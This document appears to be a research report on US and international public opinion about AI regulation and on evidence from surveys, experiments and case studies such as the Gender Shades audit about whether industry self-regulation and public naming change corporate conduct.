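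- none of the bodies listed: 17%

Even the experts, however, were among the top three choices of slightly less than half the public.

Support is much higher when questions name a specific check on companies. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In Quinnipiac's, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Neither figure shows whom people would accept as independent reviewers, or who they think should appoint and pay them. Under the White House accord, firms hire their own outside auditors, whom some supporters of independent review might not consider independent.

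Independent experts can't stop the release of an AI system unless someone gives them the power to. The public seems willing to rely on the state for this, since 80% of Verasight's respondents would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. When asked to choose between federal and state governments, 52% of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation.

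Americans trust the European Union to regulate AI about as much as they trust their own government. In a Pew survey from spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively and 43% trusted the EU to. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China.

### How the parties have shifted

Most Republicans and Democrats have little or no confidence in the US government as an AI regulator, but Democrats are now the more doubtful party. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Both times, the party out of the White House was more doubtful. But most of the president's own party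 was doubtful too, so electing a different president probably wouldn't be enough to make the government a trusted regulator.

Views of companies have also split along party lines. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, that share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. The two changes cancelled out, so the national figure stayed at 59%. Democrats may have come to associate AI firms with the Trump administration, though Pew's figures aren't enough to confirm that.

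Neither major US party has won much trust on AI. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

AI still divides the parties less than most issues do. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a 50-state survey, found that Democrats and Republicans differed little on whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough. In the three 2026 polls above, Democrats were between 13 and 24 points more likely than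 Republicans to want more regulation. The questions are worded too differently to prove a trend, and all three polls began before the November midterm elections, which could change the pattern again.

### Does trust in government go with support for regulation?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July that year. It compares people's trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies, and how risky they thought AI was, with their support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI, such as AI smarter than humans.

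On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05). But with trust in companies, trust in AI and demographic factors held constant, a one standard deviation increase in trust in government was associated with a 0.23 standard deviation increase in support for a slowdown.

The two results are compatible because people who trust one of these things tend to trust the others. Trust in government had a correlation of 0.50 with trust in AI companies and 0.39 with trust in AI technologies. Both of those went with less support for a slowdown, with coefficients of −0.27 and −0.37. Leaving the demographic factors aside, these numbers reproduce the original correlation:

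$$0.23 + 0.50 \times (-0.27) + 0.39 \times (-0.37) \approx -0.05$$

By these coefficients, the people who support a slowdown most strongly are those who trust the government but not the companies or the technology. People who trust all three support it less than people who trust none.

Perceived risk predicted support for a slowdown and for bans better than any kind of trust did. With trust held constant, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. With risk included, trust in government still had a positive coefficient, but it was smaller, at 0.16 for a slowdown and 0.12 for bans.

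The measure of trust in government is also a little misleading, because two of the three questions it averages are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents gave governments an average of 3.09 for trust but 4.79 for having the power to enforce regulations effectively. On the trust question alone, people who trusted governments less were more likely to support a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. This resembles the 2026 polls, in which many people want action from a government they don't trust.

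The AIMS data come from a single survey, so they can't show whether trust or fear causes people to support regulation. An experiment, such as the seven-country one in the next section, is better suited to testing this. The AIMS questions were about slowing or banning AI, and people may think differently about milder rules such as compulsory audits.

Flanders and Nungsari have a much larger sample but study a different attitude. They analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, which asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those who gave a clear answer either way, 57% thought it was good. A favourable view of AI doesn't imply opposition to regulation, since 57% of the people who love AI in Navigator's poll wanted more regulation of it.

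The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a belief that science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in every country. Trust was a much less consistent predictor. People with more confidence in business tended to view AI favourably. But once other attitudes were controlled for, having more confidence in government than others in their country could predict an unfavourable view.

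Flanders and Nungsari suggest that trust could matter in two ways. Some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it well, while others may welcome it because they distrust the people it would replace. The survey can't separate the two, because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution. If both explanations are right, greater trust in government would make some people warmer towards AI but would have little effect on others, or even make them less warm towards it.

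### How much weight the answers can bear

Small differences in wording can shift these figures considerably. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, while Pew found that 44% did. Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly" and Pew about regulating "effectively", and they used different samples. In February 2026, 25% told Pew that they had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 44%, because Pew asked about trust in 2025 and about degrees of confidence in 2026. Pew's 2024 and 2026 figures are a safer guide to change because the question stayed the same.

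Many people also have no settled opinion. When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's question about independent review didn't offer a "don't know" option, and 89% supported review while 11% opposed it. Some of the 89% are therefore probably agreeing with something that sounds sensible and might change their minds if they heard an argument against it.

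Some survey sponsors have an interest in the results. Google, which sells AI, worked with Ipsos on a survey across 21 countries. In that survey, 58% of people thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% preferred to protect affected industries through regulation. Neither option clearly fit people who wanted regulation to stop dangerous models. On the other side, Navigator publishes political message guidance alongside its polls, and USC ran its survey for a podcast about AI, data centres and trust. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a result wrong, and Navigator's 66% is very close to the 65% from Annenberg, an academic centre.

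Politicians may also pay little attention to a view that voters hold weakly. In October, 21% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025 and about equal to the share that chose crime or taxes. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose healthcare. A candidate could disagree with most voters about AI and still win their support by appealing to them on prices.

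The biggest reason for caution is that people keep using products from companies they distrust. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use was growing even as views of AI leaned negative, and 49% of adults now use chatbots. In a mid-February poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% had used a technology they distrust. Many people who use AI also want more regulation. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who never use AI.

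A person can distrust OpenAI and still use ChatGPT because it is useful, because an employer expects it, or because the alternatives seem no better. The last reason matters most for holding firms to account, since a firm isn't rewarded for being careful when people distrust all firms equally. Pew's 59% therefore can't be substituted for the 31% of users needed in the earlier worked example, because those users dropped only the products that reliable reporting exposed.

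## What survey experiments show about preferences and about company self-regulation

Polls can show that people who trust AI companies answer differently from people who don't, but not that trust is the reason, because the two groups also differ in age, income, politics and much else. In a survey experiment, a computer randomly decides who reads which text or sees which options, so the groups are alike on average beforehand. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text or the options caused the difference.

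In some of these experiments, people choose between ways of regulating AI. In others, researchers tell people that companies are already acting voluntarily, then measure whether people still want a law.

### Choosing between two proposals

A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of options that vary in several features at once and asks which option they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries. One pair of proposals looked like this:

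| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the regulation | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. For each pair, they picked one proposal and rated both from 1 to 7. The computer set the proposals' features at random and ruled out only pairs of identical proposals.

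Someone who picks Proposal 1 might care about safety, prefer governments to firms, or want national rules, and the researchers can't tell which from a single choice. Over 128,151 pairs, though, the other features average out, so the researchers can compare how often people chose a proposal aimed at safety with how often they chose one aimed at innovation.

Respondents preferred safety by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. They also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, by around 3 points each.

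These gaps understate people's preferences somewhat, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents couldn't choose between purposes. The published gaps imply that when the purposes differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, and that they chose a government proposal over one from technology firms only about 53% of the time. A proposal's place on the screen mattered more than whether governments or companies would write the rules, since respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. This doesn't bias the results, because the features were balanced across both positions.

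The preference for government also changed during the survey. Compared with the first block of questions, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. If it averaged 3 points overall, it must have been less than 1 point in the first block. People may have formed a view as they compared proposals, or the repetition may have pushed them towards one. The preference for safety did not change significantly between blocks.

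The results also varied by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leaned to safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
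| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern complex technology. This could explain why people in Brazil and South Africa leaned towards firms, though they did so only for AI in the workplace. The Indian and South African results are less certain than the sample sizes imply, because the online panels included few less educated people and the weighting counted some of them as more than 16 people each. Without weights, Indians significantly preferred government to firms, and the Chinese preference for safety became significant too.

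Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as innovation-led, market-led and national, is the furthest from what people want. Together, the three gaps imply that people would choose a proposal with those features about 18 points less often than its opposite. Two thirds of that difference comes from safety. The evidence against self-regulation is much weaker, and the experiment described it unusually, as regulation that technology firms develop. The description did not specify who would enforce the rules or whether firms could ignore them, so the experiment can't show what people think of a voluntary commitment.

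### Trust in firms and support for regulation

Before the choices began, Lundgren and Tallberg asked everyone whether AI requires regulation. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with low trust, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted only whether people agreed at all, they found a small positive link between trust and support for regulation. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of regulation.

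Random assignment does not help settle this disagreement, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured trust but did not vary it. Their finding is therefore also a correlation, and they had not planned to test for it when they registered the study.

Part of the explanation may be that they compared people who saw AI as equally risky. When Bullock and colleagues did the same, trust in companies no longer had a significant link with support for stronger regulation. They suggest that trust matters mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. If so, holding perceived risk constant hides most of the effect of trust.

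The questions also differed, and agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is much easier than supporting a slowdown or a ban. Someone can also trust OpenAI and still want rules for the industry. In the conjoint choices, people with high trust in technology companies favored government authority less strongly, though they still leaned slightly towards it. Trust in firms may therefore affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules at all.

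### When companies act first

The main experiments on whether voluntary action by firms lowers public support for binding rules come from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for stricter rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less supportive of strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

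Malhotra (2019) describes the procedure in a summary for Stanford's business school. The researchers first asked people how much they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a standard that companies might adopt instead. The standard was either weak (containers with 30% recycled content) or strict (70%), and either half the companies or all of them would adopt it. Finally, they asked about the ban again.

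They also ran simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would dominate:

| What companies do | Cases in which supporters of regulation dominate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All adopt a weak standard | 16% |
| All adopt a strict standard | 4% |

The weak standard achieved 52 points, compared with 64 for the strict one, presumably at much lower cost to the companies. Strict standards without broad participation made only a slight difference. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". Greenwashing means making a company look more environmentally friendly than it is.

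The simulations may make a modest effect on individuals look dramatic, because a small shift in opinion can decide many cases when the two sides are closely matched. These percentages are therefore not the shares of people who changed their minds. The same people answered before and after reading about the companies, and some may have changed their answers because they took the new information as a cue to do so.

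Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action by companies can increase support for legislation rather than reduce it. In two studies of corporate practices like sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, whether company announcements had this effect depended on people's politics. One explanation the researchers considered is that an announcement alerts people to a problem that needs regulating.

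The two findings may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies had already agreed to do, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. A company's switch to cage-free eggs shows that the change is affordable, which is an argument for requiring its competitors to do the same, but it also makes a stricter law look less necessary.

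### Accusing companies of empty promises

If a weak promise can reduce demand for a law, exposing the promise as weak might restore it. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this in Switzerland and set out the reasoning in a short formula:

$$R = R(P(L),\, M(L))$$

$R$ is the public's demand for more regulation, and $L$ is how much people think companies are already doing. $P$ is how effective people expect further regulation to be, and $M$ is how much they think further environmental action would cost companies. $R$ rises with $P$ and falls with $M$. When $L$ rises, $P$ falls because less of the problem seems left to solve, and $M$ rises because the cheap improvements seem to have been made, so $R$ falls. An accusation of greenwashing should lower $L$, and so raise $P$, lower $M$ and increase $R$.

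Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Some read about voluntary action by retailers to cut plastic waste or by car importers to cut emissions. Others read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing, and a comparison group read a neutral description of a parliamentary procedure. The retail text included a promise by supermarkets to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of all plastic waste from Swiss households.

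The accusation made people think that voluntary action was less effective and that profit and environmental protection were harder to combine, so $L$ fell as predicted. But it only slightly increased their support for government regulation ($R$).

One reason may be that many respondents already had firm views, since plastic waste and car emissions were prominent issues in Switzerland. People on the political right, whose existing views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely to increase their support for regulation. Kolcava concludes that short-term shifts in public opinion are unlikely to restrain companies, and sees more promise in organised pressure such as petitions and campaigns.

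This makes it less likely that a watchdog can get a law passed just by exposing a broken promise. Together with the American experiments, it suggests that companies can lower demand for regulation more easily than critics can raise it again. That comparison is tentative because the studies covered different countries and asked about different policies.

### Would joint AI commitments have the same effect?

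AI firms have made many joint promises of the kind that Malhotra and colleagues studied. Besides the White House and Seoul commitments, Wang and colleagues list a G7 code of conduct, a Canadian code on generative AI and a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Sixteen firms signed the 2023 White House commitments, some of which were too vague to require much. The environmental experiments suggest that a pledge with many signatories can reduce demand for a law even if it requires little of them.

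Broad participation in self-regulation may be harder to achieve in AI. If half of all food companies use recycled plastic, the public gets roughly half the benefit. But a single developer outside an AI pledge could release a dangerous model, so partial participation may not reassure people who think about catastrophic risks. Only six firms signed the September 2026 accord, and it is unclear whether the public would see them as the whole industry.

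AI firms may also start with less credibility, since few of Verasight's respondents thought the industry's proposed rules were mainly meant to protect the public. In Kolcava's formula, a promise people don't believe leaves $L$ unchanged and so has no effect on demand for regulation.

If people believe the promises, pre-emption could do more harm than the packaging example implies. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to respond to a described standard, such as 30% recycled content, and did not need to consider whether companies would meet it. Wang and colleagues scored the companies that signed the 2023 commitments on how far they had publicly shown that they were keeping them, and the average score was 52%. The public could therefore give up a law in exchange for promises that companies have only partly shown they are keeping.

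Demand for AI regulation has not fallen so far. Navigator found more support for it in early October 2026, just after the accord, than in December 2025. This makes a large pre-emptive effect less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Many respondents may not have heard of the accord, and demand might have risen further without it.

The contrast between the environmental studies also suggests that the accord could help some bills and hurt others. It might help a bill that requires outside auditors, because firms have already agreed to hire them. A bill that lets the government block a dangerous model goes well beyond the accord, and its opponents could more easily argue that firms are already dealing with the problem.

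### The missing experiments on AI firms

No published experiment seems to have tested how an AI firm's commitments, a scandal at the firm or the result of an audit affects trust in the firm or demand for regulation. The closest AI experiments vary other factors.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which some people read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns. They became more supportive of stricter oversight of AI in elections, of putting safety before innovation, and even of stopping AI development and use completely. The misconduct was by political campaigns, yet support rose for restricting the technology as a whole. A scandal at one AI firm might similarly raise support for rules on all AI firms, including the careful ones.

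News about jobs had less effect. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told people how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. On average, this changed support for regulation only modestly, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. If stories about AI safety work the same way, a technical finding such as poor protection of model weights may mostly change the views of readers who already follow the subject.

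Americans favour independent evaluation, including in polling that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites, but nobody has tested how people respond to the results, which is an especially important gap. A clean audit could raise trust in a firm that deserves it, or persuade people that no law is needed, even for firms that nobody has audited. To counter industry-wide greenwashing, Malhotra proposes that third parties monitor companies and tell the public what they find. This assumes that people would pay attention to how substantial a promise is once somebody had checked it.

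### From answers to conduct

These experiments all measured what people said shortly after reading a brief text. A real scandal can last for weeks, with repeated coverage, company denials and arguments from politicians. Repetition could make the effect larger than in an experiment, while a good rebuttal or a loss of interest could erase it.

Respondents also didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people who preferred safety to innovation didn't have to give up a useful product or pay more for one. Kolcava reduced this problem by warning everyone at the start that strict environmental measures could be costly to consumers, but respondents still didn't have to pay.

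The most important limitation for the accountability of AI firms is that the researchers measured attitudes and did not observe any companies. A firm may still decide, when opinion turns against it, that waiting for the attention to pass is cheaper than changing its conduct. Malhotra and colleagues identify another option, joining an industry-wide pledge that costs little and reduces the pressure on everyone who signs.

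## Comparing firms that were publicly named with firms that were not

Firms improve their products whether or not anyone criticises them. If a watchdog exposes a fault and the firm's next version is better, the criticism may have caused the improvement, or the next version might have been better anyway. To separate the two, researchers compare the named firm with similar firms that the critics left out. They estimate the effect of naming as

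$$(N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

where $N$ is the size of the fault at named firms and $U$ is its size at unnamed ones. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the critics had kept quiet.

The best-known comparison of this kind in AI concerns software that analyses faces, and it has only three of the four numbers.

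### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Developers could send photos to each system over the internet and get a label back, so the researchers needed no special access. They weren't completely independent of the firms, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research.

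Existing collections of test photos showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% in one, 86% in another). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women.

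Overall, the three products labelled between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, but the errors were very unevenly spread. Microsoft's product got every lighter-skinned man right and 20.8% of darker-skinned women wrong, while IBM's and Face++'s got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong. The researchers found the same pattern in South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. They checked this because poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments could have explained the uneven errors.

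They then warned the companies privately before telling the public, much as security researchers do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

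IBM's release came only two weeks after the newspaper story, which is very little time to retrain and ship a product. Either IBM acted on the warning, knowing that publicity would follow, or it had already planned an update.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two firms that the original audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos.

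| Firm | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

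The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, 19.3 at Microsoft and 30.4 at Face++. In August 2018, Amazon's product mislabelled about 85 of the 270 darker-skinned women, while Microsoft's mislabelled about four.

### Did the naming cause the improvement?

Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. The table does allow a rough check. If Amazon had improved by 17.7 points, as much as IBM, which improved least of the named firms, its error rate would have started at 49%, about as bad as tossing a coin. That seems unlikely for a product on sale, so Amazon probably improved less than the named firms did. The same calculation puts Kairos at 40%, only a little worse than IBM and Face++ in 2017, so Kairos could easily have improved as much as IBM without being publicly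 named.

The comparison also covers only five firms. All three named firms did better in 2018 than both unnamed ones, but there are only ten ways to pick three firms out of five. If naming had no effect and the auditors had chosen which firms to name at random, the named firms would still have been the three best performers one time in ten.

The researchers did not choose the firms at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI and had large market shares, which would also help a firm improve quickly. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that it was promoting its face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, including in an article by its founder. Both Amazon and Kairos had therefore already faced some criticism.

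Unnamed firms may well respond when their competitors are named. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, found that American firms with environmental ratings cut their toxic emissions more when more of their peers were rated, and that some unrated firms also cut theirs. If something similar happened in facial analysis, comparing named with unnamed firms understates the audit's effect.

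The test results could have made the named firms' products look more accurate than they were. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given the photo collection to any company, but they explained in their paper how to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, so a firm could have tuned its product to those faces. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only the answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence.

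Better scores on this task also did not mean better face recognition in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person, which is much closer to the kind of use that can lead to a wrongful arrest. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

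The error rates don't show whether the firms specifically fixed their errors on darker-skinned women or just released better models, because a generally better model would have produced much the same pattern. Microsoft's errors fell by about 93% on darker-skinned women and 92% on all faces, and Face++'s fell by 88% and 84%. IBM's fell by about half on darker-skinned women and by nearly two thirds on all faces.

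The firms' own statements are stronger evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which was an unflattering admission. Microsoft also said it had changed its training data and testing. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the response, but it clearly shows that firms could reduce the bias. The audit probably caused part of the improvement and certainly put the problem on the firms' agenda, but the comparison can't show how much of the 17.7 to 30.4 point improvement it caused.

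Gender Shades is also famous partly because the firms responded. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to any accountability, and they describe effects such as recalls, redesigns and new company policies as fairly uncommon. Raji, who is not hostile to auditing, co-wrote the paper.

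### From better accuracy to withdrawal

Some of the steps the named firms took next were easy to announce. Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. IBM also built a large, more varied collection of faces to deal with the faults the audit had found, but this created another problem for people the audit had not considered. IBM took the photos from Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

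The largest changes came in June 2020. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded, says these decisions followed George Floyd's murder and growing opposition to biometric surveillance.

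The rival causes are very strong. Mass protests against police racism were under way, San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted or banned the technology, and members of Congress were proposing bills. Comparing named and unnamed firms does not help here, because the follow-up had named Amazon in 2019 and all three firms acted in June 2020. A shared shock that month explains the timing far better than a 2018 audit does.

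The audit probably contributed to the withdrawals by supplying facts. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop marketing face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Without the protests, the shareholders' request and Harris's letters might have achieved little. But the protesters and legislators could point to published error rates, which made it harder for the firms to defend the technology.

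Some of the change has lasted. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, by the audit's fifth anniversary IBM no longer made facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft had announced it would retire gender classification. The fault that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in Microsoft's software therefore ended with the feature's removal, which no accuracy audit had recommended.

### Sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

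In the early 1990s, campaigners and journalists exposed low pay in the Indonesian factories that made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Indonesian law required manufacturers to complete an annual survey, which recorded pay before and after the campaigns at thousands of plants, both targeted and untargeted. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) used the survey to compare the two groups and found large increases in real wages at the targeted plants.

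The averages in an earlier version, Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, show how the method works. Between 1990 and 1996, yearly pay for unskilled workers at exporting plants that made textiles, shoes and clothes rose from \$623 to \$886. At exporting plants in other industries it rose from \$824 to \$905. The difference-in-differences is

$$(886 - 623) - (905 - 824) = 263 - 81 = 182$$

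Activism doesn't account for all of that \$182. Indonesia's government roughly doubled the real minimum wage in the same years, under threat of losing American trade privileges, and a higher minimum raises pay most where pay is lowest. Harrison and Scorse therefore also compared plants within the textile, shoe and clothing industries. Foreign-owned and exporting plants in the districts where activists concentrated their efforts raised real wages by 20 to 25% more than other such plants in the same industries. Skilled workers in those districts saw no such effect, which fits a campaign about the lowest-paid workers.

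Jobs did not disappear on the scale that critics of the movement had predicted. The 2010 version found no significant effect on employment, though investment and profits fell and smaller plants became more likely to close. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, concluded that activism had probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia. They also note that activism may have contributed to American pressure for a higher minimum wage. If so, the comparison between plants misses the part of activism's effect that came through the state.

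The pay rises were cheap for the brands. Factory labour made up about 4% of the cost of a \$90 Nike shoe. If that cost is taken as the full price, doubling wages would have added about \$3.60 a pair. Harrison and Scorse doubt that campaigns would work as well in industries with thinner margins and no famous brands.

This is much better evidence than Gender Shades that naming firms can change their conduct, because it has a baseline, thousands of plants and a way to separate out the effect of the main rival cause. Its weakness is that activists targeted the districts with the best-known brands, and those brands may have been planning to raise pay for reasons the survey didn't record.

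### Bad ratings, good ratings and share prices

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings from an independent agency. Investors used the ratings to pick responsible companies and avoid irresponsible ones. The study was close to an experiment because the agency had expanded its coverage, so firms were rated for the first time without having done anything to prompt it.

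The researchers expected poor ratings to have the most effect, especially on firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. The results broadly matched this expectation. Firms with poor initial ratings later improved more than other firms, mainly when they were in heavily regulated industries or could still improve cheaply. Regulation makes the effect of the ratings harder to interpret, since a polluter with a bad rating may be worried about inspectors as well as investors.

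Public praise can lead firms to do less of what they were praised for. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research on companies that gave less after being publicly rated as generous donors. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) The researchers suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and didn't want the extra attention. Financial analysts and large investors did penalise firms with favourable ratings, though more slowly. The effect of a public rating therefore depends on who reads it, and a firm whose investors dislike spending on safety might prefer not to be ranked first.

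Investors react to protests too. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, examined protests against American companies that *The New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they used the rest of the market as the comparison group by calculating the company's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price beyond what the market's overall movement would predict.

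Share prices fell by 0.4 to 1.0% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Prices fell further when the articles were longer. The number of protesters made no difference, and boycotts had no more effect than other kinds of protest, which surprised the researchers, BYU News reported. Protests had more influence when they concerned a group the company depended on, and less when the press had already covered the company heavily, perhaps because investors had plenty of other information about it.

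For a company worth \$500 billion, a fall of that size is \$2 billion to \$5 billion, which is enough for an executive to notice. But King and Soule measured how investors reacted, not whether the companies changed anything. Their sample also includes only protests that a major newspaper reported, so it provides little evidence about the many that nobody covered.

### Would naming work for catastrophic risks?

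Publicly naming firms seems to have worked best when outsiders could measure the fault, the firm could fix it cheaply and the public knew the brand. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Only Chatterji and Toffel set out to test whether cheap fixes matter, and the claim about brands rests mostly on how Harrison and Scorse explain their own result.

Leading AI firms easily meet the condition about brands, since their chatbots are household names. But fame may matter less than it appears to. Face++ was little known to the American public and said less about the audit than IBM or Microsoft did, at least in English, yet its error rate fell furthest. Its customers were developers who could switch to a competitor, and the audit had just shown them how the competitors compared. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several firms at once creates this kind of pressure, because none wants to be the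 last to respond. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's product alone, Amazon responded by defending the technology. Recurring grades of AI developers also name several firms together, so they should have the same advantage.

Measurement is a much bigger obstacle. Each portrait in the Gender Shades test had a known answer, any paying developer could run the test, and Raji and Buolamwini repeated it for all five firms in one day. Outsiders can test a few safeguards against catastrophe similarly, for example by sending a public chatbot requests for help with a weapon and counting how many it answers. But they can't see how a firm uses models it has not released, or whether it would hold back a dangerous one. An outside evaluator given access might find out, but a firm that expects to be named in public has less reason to grant it.

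Critics tend to name firms for visible failings, such as a missing safety framework or an unpublished test result. This is useful, but it encourages firms to improve what outsiders can see and neglect the rest. IBM's figure of 3.5% shows how much a firm can change even a simple error rate by choosing a favourable method, and tests for dangerous capabilities involve many more such choices.

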